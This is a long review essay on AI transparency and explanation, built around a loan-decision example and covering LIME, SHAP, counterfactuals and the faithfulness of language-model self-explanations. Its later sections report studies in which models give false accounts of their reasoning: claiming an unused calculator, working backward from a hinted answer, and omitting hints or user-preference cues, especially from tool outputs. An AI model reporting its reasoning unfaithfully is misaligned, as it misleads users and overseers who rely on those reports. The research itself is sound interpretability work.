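If transparency is always relative to a person, we need a way to tell whether that person understands the system. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez (2024) proposes a practical test, which a person passes if she can use a machine-learning system successfully and draw correct inferences from it.

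A true explanation can leave a person understanding rather little of a system. The bank truthfully told the applicant with 50 points that she would have got the loan without the missed payment. She can't work out from this that cutting her debts to under 20 per cent of her income would raise her score to 65 and get her the loan. Nor can she work out that she will have 85 points if she just keeps up her payments for two years, in the same job and with the same account. With the points table, she could work out both.

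*The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, an earlier paper by Páez, argued that research on explainable AI should aim for understanding suited to the background and interests of the people concerned. Nobody expects a doctor or parole officer who uses a black box to become a computer scientist. Yet AI researchers often build explanations that suit themselves, a habit Miller and colleagues called "the inmates running the asylum". Páez also distinguishes understanding from trust. Two people can understand a system equally well, but the one with more to lose may be unwilling to act on its output.

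Zednik sets out what different people need to know about a system that assesses loan applications. The bank teller must know the format for dates of birth, since a date in the wrong order makes the output meaningless. The manager who decides must know that a result of 0.794 means a fairly high risk. A regulator must be able to tell whether the system has learned to treat a foreign birthplace as a sign of risk, and the applicant needs to know which facts counted against her. Only the developer has to know the parameters or other internal workings. Zednik observes that for several of these people, making the system transparent means having them "look out" at the incomes and birthplaces that the numbers stand for, rather than inside the system.

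The past borrowers whose records trained the model have different needs. Tomsett and colleagues point out that these people never see the system's outputs, so explanations of individual decisions are no use to them. One of them might ask the bank to delete her record and assume that this changes the model. The deletion takes effect at once in a nearest-neighbour model, which looks up past cases directly, but a neural network's weights don't change until the bank retrains it.

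*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) argues that roles are too coarse and too static a way to sort people, and that they mix up what people know with what they need. An auditor may want the same case-by-case detail as a developer without having the developer's training. People also change roles. In a bail case that Tomsett and colleagues describe, the defendant's lawyers become examiners of the system once there is an appeal. The A in the formula is better defined by what someone knows than by their job title.

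Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, set three conditions for information about a system. It should be user-appropriate, so that the person can understand its content, style and level of detail. It should be user-centred, so that it helps explain what she sees when she uses the system. It should also be honest, which has to be a separate condition because a soothing falsehood could easily meet the other two. Lipton is a co-author, although Lipton's three levels from 2016 put transparency in the model. Mei and colleagues also describe how firms can mislead people with too much information, for example by giving users the hyperparameters (settings that the developer picks before training) instead of information they can use.

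IEEE 7001, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, sets transparency requirements according to who needs the transparency. Héder, who describes the approved draft in *ERCIM News*, lists the groups as users, the general public or bystanders, and experts. The experts include certification agencies and auditors, incident investigators, and advisers in lawsuits. Héder considers the mathematical methods of explainable AI to be for experts, while someone using a music service may need only a line about what other listeners enjoyed. The refused applicant fits this scheme awkwardly. She doesn't operate the bank's system, so she counts as a bystander, though she has far more at stake than most bystanders.

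### When the audience is mistaken, at fault or replaced

People can feel that they understand a system when they don't. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, most people who meet conflicting explanations of an algorithm have no way to choose between them, and may settle on whichever fits what they already believe. If "transparent to A" meant only that A feels she understands, a bank could make its system transparent with a well-written letter. Páez's test rules this out because it depends on whether the applicant's inferences are right, however confident she is. But the test requires questioning real people, so the account loses the main convenience of the rival view, that an inspector only has to look at the model.

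A developer could also blame users for failing to understand a system, and some opacity does come from their lack of training. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* calls this "technical illiteracy", a term it takes from the sociologist Jenna Burrell. A bank that has published its model's weights could use the term to argue that understanding them is the public's responsibility. Defining transparency as a relation between system and person doesn't determine whether the applicant should take a statistics course or the bank should write a clearer letter. *Transparency as Answerability* puts the burden on the system by making the information needs of each role into design goals. That seems fair for lending, since the bank chose the model, but it is a judgement about responsibility that doesn't follow from any definition of transparency. Defining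 transparency as a property of the model wouldn't protect applicants from being blamed either, because a points table would then count as transparent however few of them could follow it.

The third objection is that a system can stop being transparent without itself changing. Suppose all the loan officers who can read the points table retire in June, and their replacements cannot read it. The system was transparent to the staff in May and is opaque to the staff in July, though nobody has touched the file. Humphreys's definition allows for this because it is relative to a time, but a regulator who had certified the system in May would still find the change strange.

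Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds a worse problem. If an element of a process is relevant only when it matters to the agent's own inquiry, then a person who doesn't care how the process works can't be ignorant of any relevant element, so the process isn't opaque to her. The neural network would become transparent to the applicant if she lost interest in it. Beisbart adds that people are sometimes ignorant for reasons unrelated to the system. A loan officer who has never opened the folder containing the points table doesn't know what is in it, but nothing prevents her from finding out.

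### Transparency as a disposition

Beisbart therefore proposes that opacity is a disposition, a tendency to resist knowledge and understanding. Solubility is also a disposition. Salt in a cupboard is soluble because it would dissolve if someone put it in water. Similarly, a system can be hard to understand even when nobody is trying to understand it.

Beisbart measures a method's opacity by how hard it would be for average scientists to find out and understand why the method gave the outcome it did. These scientists know the model and how it was programmed, and have just run it for the first time. On this measure, opacity comes in degrees.

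Understanding is part of the definition because knowing all the steps is not enough. Beisbart imagines a super-scientist called Susan who knows every computation in a simulation and has checked them all. She may still be unable to say which earlier steps made a later value high, or what would have happened if one step had gone differently. The climate model HadCM3 predicted that the average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. To understand why it predicted this, a scientist would need to be able to infer how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently, and what would have to be different for the predicted rise to be 0.32 metres. Similarly, someone who spends weeks with a calculator working through the lender's network and gets 0.41 may know every step without understanding why the result is 0.41.

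A compromise between the two accounts is to call a system transparent if a specified kind of observer, given specified access and time, could come to understand it well enough for a specified purpose. Transparency still depends on a person and a purpose, but whoever writes the standard fixes both in advance, as a building code fixes the height of a step. Under this definition, the retirements in June and the applicant's boredom make no difference. The points table counts as transparent to loan officers even though it is in an unopened folder. If the audience named in the standard could not understand a system, the developer cannot blame that audience.

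The compromise depends heavily on the choice of observer. Beisbart picks average scientists because the subject is science, and reasons that laypeople won't understand anything these scientists can't. But an average scientist could understand a logistic regression in minutes, and that wouldn't show that the loan applicant could. A standard for lending needs a different observer, and if the standard is a law, legislators or courts have to choose one.

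The tools an observer may use also matter. Beisbart considers the objection that scientists can answer "what if" questions by rerunning the simulation, and replies that this takes a great deal of computer time. That is a good reply for climate models, but the lender's network runs in a fraction of a second, so an auditor could try a thousand altered applications in less time than it takes to interview one applicant. Beisbart also replies that the machine should not count as part of the person trying to understand it, but is unsure about this. If the standard allows test runs, the network becomes much less opaque, even to someone who has not examined its weights.

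### A dead language and a machine reader

Suppose the bank's points table survives only as a program in a computer language that nobody alive can read. On the relational account, the program is opaque to everyone today. On the dispositional account, whether it is transparent depends on whether the stated observer could learn the language. If a competent programmer could learn it in a week from a manual in the bank's archive, the program is transparent to competent programmers. The dispositional account seems to give the better answer, since the program is simple and the only obstacle is that nobody has opened the manual.

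Now suppose the archive burns down. The program is unchanged, but no programmer could work out what it does in any reasonable time. We could say that a fire in another building has made the program opaque, but that is at least as strange as saying that the retirements did. Or we could say that it is still transparent because a programmer with the manual could read it, but that doesn't help an auditor who has no manual. Tomsett and colleagues suggest a way out by defining a system to include its documentation. On that definition, the fire made the system less transparent by destroying part of it. A regulator who wanted lasting transparency would then require the bank to keep the manual with the code.

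The other case is a model that only another AI can follow. This second AI would pass Páez's test perfectly and could infer what any change to an application would do. Humphreys's definition refers to cognitive agents, not just humans, and Greif notes that Humphreys had in mind forms of science that would be accessible to AI systems but not to people. On his definition, the model would be transparent to the AI and essentially opaque to everyone at the bank. On Beisbart's definition, which considers only humans, it would just be opaque.

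Philosophers had a similar argument about the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring countries share a colour. Appel and Haken's proof relied on a computer to check more than a thousand configurations. Thomas Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians could not survey the proof. Paul Teller objected that Appel and Haken had surveyed it with a computer's help.

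Teller's view works well for people who want to know whether something is correct. An auditor checking whether the model penalises foreign birthplaces could reasonably rely on an AI that had proved accurate on models she could check for herself. The view works less well for the loan officer. Müller argues that the present aim of explainable AI is to let the people who use a system explain the decisions they base on it. An officer who can only report that another AI has understood the model has given the applicant no reason for the refusal.

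## Transparency and explanation

A refused applicant usually asks the bank for an explanation, and seldom for the model. Esposito (2023), in *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, rejects the common assumption that explanation and transparency go together, and the lender's two models show that either can exist without the other.

Suppose the bank prints its points table on the back of the application form and sends refused applicants a letter that gives no reason. The bank has not explained its decision, but the table is transparent, so any refused applicant can add up her points and work out why the bank refused her.

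Now suppose the bank uses its neural network, which has 14,301 parameters, and refuses an applicant because the output for her is 0.41, below the cutoff. An analyst runs her application again without the missed payment and gets 0.63, which is above the cutoff. The analyst tells her that she would have got the loan if she hadn't missed the payment. This is a truthful explanation of the refusal, even though neither of them knows how the network works.

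This separation is clearest if transparency is a property of the model. If transparency instead means that a person understands enough for her purpose, then explaining a system is a way of making it transparent for that purpose. On this view, the analyst's sentence made the network transparent to the applicant if she wanted to find out whether the missed payment mattered. The network is still opaque to her if she wants to know whether the bank treats people like her fairly.

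### Three methods on one small network

The analyst's explanation is post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure accounts for the output after the fact and leaves the model unchanged. Common post-hoc methods include local approximation, Shapley values and counterfactuals. They are easiest to compare on the network with 21 parameters, which is small enough that its output can be listed for every combination of inputs. The inputs are whether the applicant has a high income, whether they have missed one payment or none, and whether they have been in their job for over three years ("long service"). The bank lends if the output is above zero.

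| | No missed payment | One missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| High income, long service | 2.22 | −0.15 |
| High income, short service | 1.72 | 0.19 |
| Lower income, long service | 1.04 | −1.18 |
| Lower income, short service | 0.31 | −0.74 |

The refused applicant has a high income, long service and one missed payment, so her output is −0.15. A missed payment always lowers the output and a high income always raises it. Long service raises the output for people with no missed payments but lowers it for people with one. Training can leave a network with quirks like this, which no banker would design.

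The best-known local approximation method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to work on any model. Call the opaque model f. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, runs f on each, and looks for a simple model g that minimises

misfit between g and f near the case + complexity of g.

The misfit is the squared difference between the two outputs, added up over the copies, with the closest copies counting most.

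For the applicant, take her own case and the three cases that differ from hers in one fact. This formula matches the network exactly on all four:

g = 1.53 + 1.03 (high income) − 2.37 (missed payment) − 0.34 (long service).

It is much easier to read than 21 parameters, but it holds only near her case. It implies that long service also lowers the output by 0.34 for someone with a high income and no missed payments, but in the network, long service raises that output by 0.50.

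Ribeiro and colleagues kept g simple by limiting how many inputs it could use. If the limit is two and the four cases count equally, the best formula is

g = 1.02 + 1.20 (high income) − 2.20 (missed payment).

This is shorter, but it gives the applicant a score of 0.02, and with that score she would have got the loan. It also leaves out her long service. Without that service, the network's output would have been 0.19 and the bank would have lent to her.

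Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge both sorts of problem. A model may be so irregular, even for inputs close to the case being explained, that no simple formula matches it. The explanation may also be unable to express the model's reason. Highlighting patches of a photograph, for example, cannot show why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how far the explanation departs from the model and showing this to the user. Another difficulty is that LIME picks its altered copies at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) traces part of the uncertainty in LIME's explanations to this sampling, and Páez notes that a second run on the same image can pick out different features.

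Even so, a local approximation can expose a bad model that scores well on a test. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell forum posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94 per cent of the held-back posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. People did not need to understand the model to see from this that it would fail elsewhere.

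Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use them to divide a model's output among its inputs, under the name SHAP. The method adds the facts about a case one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the output changes when each fact comes in. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that simply add up a share for each input, only this one meets three conditions:

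- The shares, added to the starting value, equal the model's output.
- A missing fact gets no share.
- If the model changes so that a fact contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its share does not fall.

If the facts in a points table are treated as independent, each fact's share is its points multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. The three-line table gives 2 points for a high income, takes off 3 for each missed payment and adds 1 for long service. Suppose half of all applicants have a high income, 60 per cent have long service, and the average number of missed payments is 0.4. The average score is then 0.4. The applicant's high income contributes +1, her missed payment −1.8 and her long service +0.4. Adding these to the average gives her score of 0.

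If she applies to a lender that uses the same table but whose applicants average 1.2 missed payments, the average score is −2 and her single missed payment has a share of +0.6. The share is positive because she has missed fewer payments than that lender's average applicant, but the missed payment still takes 3 points off her score. An applicant who reads "+0.6" as a fact about the table will wrongly conclude that a missed payment adds points. Lundberg and Lee themselves write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself".

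The comparison for the small network is a single reference applicant with a lower income, short service and no missed payments, for whom the output is 0.31. Averaging over the six possible orders of adding the three features gives Shapley values of +1.17 for high income, −1.77 for the missed payment and +0.14 for long service. Long service therefore helped her a little according to its Shapley value, but hurt her according to the local approximation, which gave it −0.34. Neither result is a mistake, because the Shapley calculation includes orders in which long service is added before the missed payment, when it still helps, while the local approximation uses only cases close to hers.

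Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation. The bank's larger network uses forty facts, which have over a trillion combinations, so in practice software estimates the values. Many estimation methods assume that the facts are independent of each other, so they may run the model on people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with twenty years in the same job.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have altered the outcome. With the three-line points table, one fewer missed payment would raise the applicant's score from 0 to 3 and get her the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell made the method prominent in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a paper on automated decisions and EU data-protection law. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. As Páez points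 out, they put acting ahead of "merely" understanding.

The small network gives the applicant two counterfactuals that each change one fact. Her output would be 2.22 without the missed payment and 0.19 with short service. Which change is smaller depends on how it is measured, and the network's parameters don't determine which measure to use. She can't undo a missed payment, but she could shorten her service by changing jobs, which would turn the refusal into an approval if her income stayed high.

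A counterfactual that the bank has checked by rerunning the model is accurate about that one altered case. It leaves out everything else, including any other change that would have reversed the decision. If the bank mentions only the missed payment, the applicant will probably assume that her five years in the job did not count against her.

### Must an explanation match the process?

*Faithfulness* is the usual term for how closely an explanation matches what the model did. The two-input formula is easy to understand but unfaithful, and Esposito's argument implies that this need not be a defect.

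Esposito, a sociologist, thinks people apply a double standard to machines. When a colleague explains a decision, we ask for reasons, not for an account of what happened in the colleague's brain, and the colleague usually puts those reasons together afterwards to suit whoever is asking. Esposito takes from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann the view that thoughts never pass from one mind to another, and that each person forms her own thoughts from what the other offers. An explanation is therefore more communication, and it succeeds if the listener understands enough to respond, object or take the matter further.

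Esposito argues that if people can explain themselves without revealing how their brains work, machines can too. A separate procedure can produce the explanation after the model has finished, or the system can produce it itself, as when a language model describes its own reasoning. The explanation doesn't have to use the same information as the model, and Esposito expects that it usually won't. Developers then don't have to give up performance by simplifying the model to make it explainable.

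Keenan and Sokol (2023), in *Mind the Gap!*, build on Luhmann and Esposito to argue that explanation should be a dialogue. People differ in what they know and want, so a single explanation, however well optimised, will fail many of them. But Keenan and Sokol also accept that methods that explain a model's output after the fact often cannot guarantee correct explanations, and so may mislead.

The comparison with neurons shows that an explanation can leave out most of the process, but it doesn't show that the reasons given needn't be true. Suppose a loan officer turns someone down because of her accent but tells her it was because of a payment she had missed. The applicant understands this explanation. She can respond, object and spend two years improving her record, so it passes Esposito's test, but she is contesting the wrong thing. The explanation is faulty because it gives a false reason,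 not because it leaves out what happened in the officer's neurons.

Even people who design after-the-fact explanation methods usually require explanations to be more than understandable. Ribeiro and colleagues require an explanation to match the model's behavior at least for inputs similar to the one being explained. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, define an explanation as both accurate and easy to understand.

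Requiring a perfect match would be too strict, though. Engineers still use Newton's laws to understand why bridges stand, even though the laws are strictly false. Páez similarly suggests that a simplified model of a network only has to be "true enough". The two-input formula is true enough to tell the applicant what would have happened without the missed payment, since it gives the correct 2.22, but it is useless for finding out whether long service hurt her. She can't know which questions she can safely use it to answer unless someone with access to the network checks.

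### Explanation as a substitute for disclosure

Usually only the bank has that access. Some legal scholars therefore object that replacing transparency with explanation can reinforce secrecy. Disclosure lets outsiders examine the material themselves, while an explanation gives them only the owner's description of what the owner chooses to describe. Once regulators accept such descriptions as transparency, a company can appear open without revealing how its system works or giving up its trade secrets.

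The small network shows how much freedom this gives the bank. The bank can choose between two true counterfactuals, and it will presumably tell the applicant about the missed payment and not about her long service. It can also choose between a method that gives long service −0.34 and one that gives it +0.14. It can therefore hide the network's strangest feature from her without lying. Researchers have shown that dishonest owners can go further and rig explanations so that a biased model looks fair.

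Opponents of disclosure argue that most people cannot read a model, and that those who can may learn to cheat it. The applicant would get little from a list of weights, but a journalist, researcher or regulator could run the published model on a thousand invented applicants and find out how it treats long service. On cheating, Rudin answers that a well-designed score is hard to game in a harmful way, because people raise a good credit score by paying their debts.

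The secrecy objection does not apply to a bank that publishes its model and writes clear letters. Esposito wants explanations to give people control over the systems that affect them, and they will have more control if somebody other than the bank can check whether the letters are true.

### Whether these are explanations at all

Philosophers also disagree about whether the output of methods like LIME counts as an explanation. Páez argued that research on explainable AI should aim at understanding rather than explanation. In reply, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher claimed in *What is Interpretability?* (2020) that neural networks had always been explainable.

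They apply four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science. In the oldest, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out in 1948, explaining an event means deducing it from laws and particular facts. For example, a steel ball moves across a table because magnets attract ferrous metals and someone has put a magnet nearby. For a neural network, the weights and the rule for turning an output into a decision serve as the laws, and the inputs are the particular facts. The pencil-and-paper calculation that ends in −0.15 would be an explanation of this kind.

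Erasmus and colleagues conclude that complexity makes the explanation of a network harder to understand but never makes the network less explainable, since a deduction with a billion steps is still a deduction. They use "interpretation" to mean turning one explanation into another that people understand better. In their scheme, LIME and SHAP are interpretations that approximate the original explanation and are local, meaning they cover only part of what it covers.

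Páez replies that this claim is either trivial or false. It is trivial if an "explanation" is just whatever produced the output, known or not, because every output then has one. If an explanation must be a true account that somebody can give, Páez denies that one is always available. Hempel required laws to be general, but a list of weights describes one artefact built for one job. Páez adds that many different sets of weights can predict equally well, so nobody can verify which set produced a given output.

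The argument about laws is good, at least against the use of Hempel's account. The argument about verification is weak for the bank, because the bank has the file and can read the weights it used. It is stronger for an outsider who can only submit applications and see the results.

Both sides agree that complexity makes understanding harder, so much of their dispute is about the word "explanation". The word still matters to anyone who has been promised one. A bank would meet Erasmus and colleagues' standard for explaining its decision if it sent the applicant all 14,301 weights, her forty facts and the cutoff. Páez would replace "explainable AI" with "understandable AI", and the bank would then have failed, because the applicant could do nothing with that information.

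### What non-experts understand

Paterakis and colleagues say that after-the-fact methods often produce explanations that mean little to non-experts. In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether talking to a chatbot helps. They recruited 60 people from business, engineering, the humanities and science, none of whom had taken part in research on explainable AI.

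The participants saw images that three image-recognition models had labelled identically, along with an explanation of each model's decision. They had to use only the explanations to pick the model that would be most accurate on new images. The models' accuracies were 84.1, 71.6 and 56.5 per cent. Each participant saw one of four types of explanation: LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM (a heat map of the regions that mattered most) or Integrated Gradients (which scores pixels by tracking the model's output as a blank image gradually turns into the real one).

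Everyone did the task twice. In between, a third spent 15 minutes reading about the explanations alone, a third talked to an ordinary chatbot that could process images, and a third talked to a version of it that the researchers had trained to answer questions about explanations. The table gives the percentage of correct choices before and after.

| Type of explanation | Reading alone | Ordinary chatbot | Trained chatbot |
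|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 36 → 32 | 36 → 44 | 36 → 52 |
| Grad-CAM | 80 → 84 | 76 → 84 | 80 → 92 |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 → 24 | 24 → 28 | 20 → 44 |
| SHAP | 44 → 48 | 48 → 60 | 48 → 80 |

Guessing would give a score of about 33 per cent. Before any help, people could use the heat maps well, did little better than guessing with LIME and SHAP, and did worse than guessing with Integrated Gradients. After another 15 minutes with the same material, the average score across the four types of explanation rose only from 45 to 47 per cent. With the trained chatbot, it rose from 46 to 67 per cent.

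Each figure in the table comes from only five people, so the rise from 48 to 80 per cent for SHAP could easily be smaller or larger in another sample. The overall difference between the groups is more reliable and supports Keenan and Sokol's case for dialogue. The participants' questions suggest why a static explanation fails. Of the 358 they asked, 87 were about basics, such as what a deep learning model is, and 168 were about the explanation they were shown, such as what the colours in a SHAP image mean.

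Zhang and colleagues chose images for which the more accurate models had the more sensible-looking explanations, because they wanted to test whether people could understand an explanation that contained useful information. They accept that explanations do not always reflect how a model works. The experiment therefore measures intelligibility and does not test faithfulness. Picking the best of three image models is also a very different task from finding out why a bank refused a loan.

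People also trusted the explanations more after talking to the trained chatbot. For SHAP, their average trust rose from 4.2 to 5.3 on a seven-point scale, while it barely changed in the group that read alone. Yet three annotators who checked a sample of the trained chatbot's answers rated about one in six as factually wrong.

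## When a system gives an account of itself

"Understandable by itself" can also mean that a system produces its own account of how it reached its output. Until recently, few systems could do this. The lender's neural network produces only a number, so an explanation has to come from an analyst or a separate method such as LIME. A large language model produces text, so the lender can ask it for both the decision and the reasons.

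A model can give its reasons by writing out intermediate steps before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought, or by describing its method afterward when somebody asks. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought, largely because the answers are often better. Both kinds of explanation are in ordinary prose, so an applicant who could do nothing with 14,301 weights can follow a paragraph about her missed payment.

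### What a self-report would need

A system's account of itself makes the system transparent to a user only if she understands the account, it matches what the model did, and what the model did helped to produce it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls the last condition grounding, and gives the example of a model that describes itself as a transformer, the usual design for language models. The description is accurate, but the model may produce it only because it learned that sentence in training. If the model would have given the same report whatever happened inside it, the report is not evidence of what happened, even if it is true.

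Lindsey sets two further conditions for introspection. The model must not infer its state by reading its own earlier output, and it must represent the state internally before reporting it. These conditions matter to whether machines can introspect, but the applicant doesn't need the model to meet them. If the model rereads its own notes and correctly reports that the missed payment decided the outcome, she still learns what she wanted to know.

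### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Checking a system's account of how it reached an answer requires knowing the process it actually used. Nobody knows that process for a loan decision, but it is easier to trace for addition. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, works out 36 + 59 without writing any steps.

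They trained a more readable stand-in for parts of the model, made of 30 million units called features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing. To see what a feature responds to in addition, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when it was active. They then traced which features influenced which on the way to the answer:

1. Some features make a rough estimate. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and that feeds one for "the sum is near 92".
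2. At the same time, other features work on the last digits. They lead to a memorised entry for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and from there to "the sum ends in 5".
3. The two results combine. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They also traced this longer conversation and found the same features active as before. The model did combine the 6 and the 9, as it said, but the trace shows that it used an estimate instead of carrying the 1.

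Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but it learned to add because training adjusted its parameters until the answers were right. Nothing in that procedure links the two skills.

The trace describes the stand-in, so the researchers also tested Claude directly. The feature for 6 plus 9 was active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was published in 1995 (1959 + 36). Replacing it with the feature for 9 plus 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model uses the feature to get the last digit.

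The model's explanation correctly proves that 36 + 59 is 95, which is enough for a user who only wants to check the sum. But it is a poor guide to how the model will do on other sums. It describes the schoolbook method, which works for numbers of any length, while the model actually combines a rough estimate with a memorised last digit, which may not work for longer numbers.

Other models add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating the helix. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds. A user can't find out which of these methods her model uses from an explanation it learned from textbooks.

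Tracing is still far from a routine check. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the work takes a few hours even for a prompt of only tens of words.

### Reasoning written before the answer

A chain of thought is more likely to be part of the process, because the model reads its earlier steps as it writes later ones. It clearly was in one of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, where the model needed the square root of 0.64 and wrote that it was working from the square root of 64. A trace of the model's computation showed that it did so.

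The model did worse when it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out unaided. In one run it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none. In another, the prompt included a final answer of 4, supposedly worked out by hand, and the last step was to multiply the cosine by 5. The trace showed that the model divided 4 by 5 and gave the result, 0.8, as the cosine. Anyone checking the written steps would see that 5 times 0.8 is 4 and might well accept them.

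Tracing is too slow to show how common this is, so most researchers use a quicker test. They ask a model a question, ask it again with a hint added, and look at the cases where the answer changes to the one in the hint. Since the hint is the only difference, it probably caused the change, and an accurate account should mention it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, in 39 per cent.

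Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints pointing to a wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and a further language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Overall it did in 69.7 per cent of cases, ranging from 39.7 per cent for the worst model to 89.9 per cent for the best. Size made little difference, but the kind of hint mattered a great deal:

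| What the hint claimed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data label gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The higher overall figure does not show progress since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies and rose from 39 to 74.8 per cent, but Young thinks more explicit hints, a more generous judge and possible updates to the model account for the difference. A second way of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave 82.6 per cent instead of 69.7. A single "faithfulness rate" therefore depends as much on the test as on the model, although every version of the test found a substantial number of silent cases.

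Users may see even less. Young also searched for telltale words such as "professor" and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same data, found that the reasoning and the answer differed in whether they mentioned the hint in 55.4 per cent of 10,506 cases. Brevity may explain some of these omissions, but an applicant who sees only the final answer can't tell whether it leaves out a trivial detail or the reason she was refused.

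### Influences from outside the question

A bank's system would probably encounter hints in the files it looked up rather than in the question. Those files might include a series of emails in which a branch manager complains about lending to the self-employed. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this sort of case in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, using 15 open-weight models, some of them among the largest available.

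Gema and colleagues gave the models questions with no agreed answer, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of what the user would like to hear. The evidence appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool, such as a search of the user's email. It either summarized the user's views plainly or consisted of raw material from which the model had to infer them. The researchers kept only cases where the model took no firm side when the evidence was absent. Among answers that followed the user's preference, they counted how often the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

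All 15 models recorded the preference less often when it came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points, even though the text was identical. All 15 also recorded it less often when they had to infer it. The 11 models that took a separate reading test identified the preference correctly more than 80 per cent of the time, so an inability to read the raw material doesn't explain this second drop.

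Telling models to name their sources and say how each one shaped the answer had mixed results. It narrowed the gap in openness between tool and message on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about preferences in the user's message. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably help either.

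Gema and colleagues also measured how much the reasoning helps an outside checker. They had another language model score transcripts for signs of tailoring. Given one tailored and one untailored transcript, it scored the tailored one higher a little over 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Showing it the chain of thought as well as the answer raised this by one or two percentage points when the preference was in the user's message, but made no detectable difference when the preference came through a tool. The chain of thought helped a weaker checker slightly more in both cases.

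These tests measure whether the reasoning leaves something out. Lanham and colleagues had tested something different on earlier Claude models, which was whether the reasoning affects the answer. They cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. How much it changed depended heavily on the task. According to the review of this research in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, but models also often keep writing long after they have settled on one. So a chain of thought is probably most informative on hard problems. If a model could easily decide a loan application without writing out its reasoning, the reasons it wrote might have played no part in the decision.

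### Can a model report what is happening inside it?

While hint experiments change a model's input, Lindsey changed its activations, the numbers that its units pass on as it runs. To get a pattern for a word such as "ocean", Lindsey recorded the activations when Claude was asked about oceans and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added this pattern to the activations while asking the model whether it detected an "injected thought" and, if so, what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes before the word had appeared in its output and then named the concept.

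Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two strongest models in the study, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the best setting. It reported no detections in 100 trials without an injection. In one odd failure, after an injection of "ocean", the reply was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Later work shows how much these reports depend on training and wording. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, detected 10.8 per cent of injections at one strength, with no false alarms. Before it was trained as an assistant, the model reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether there was one or not. Removing the internal pattern behind the assistant version's refusals raised detection to 63.8 per cent and false alarms to 7.3 per cent. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and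 colleagues raised detection in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, mostly by having it first read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model's internal activity had shown signs of the injection even when its answers denied it. A developer can therefore make a model more or less likely to report the same internal event.

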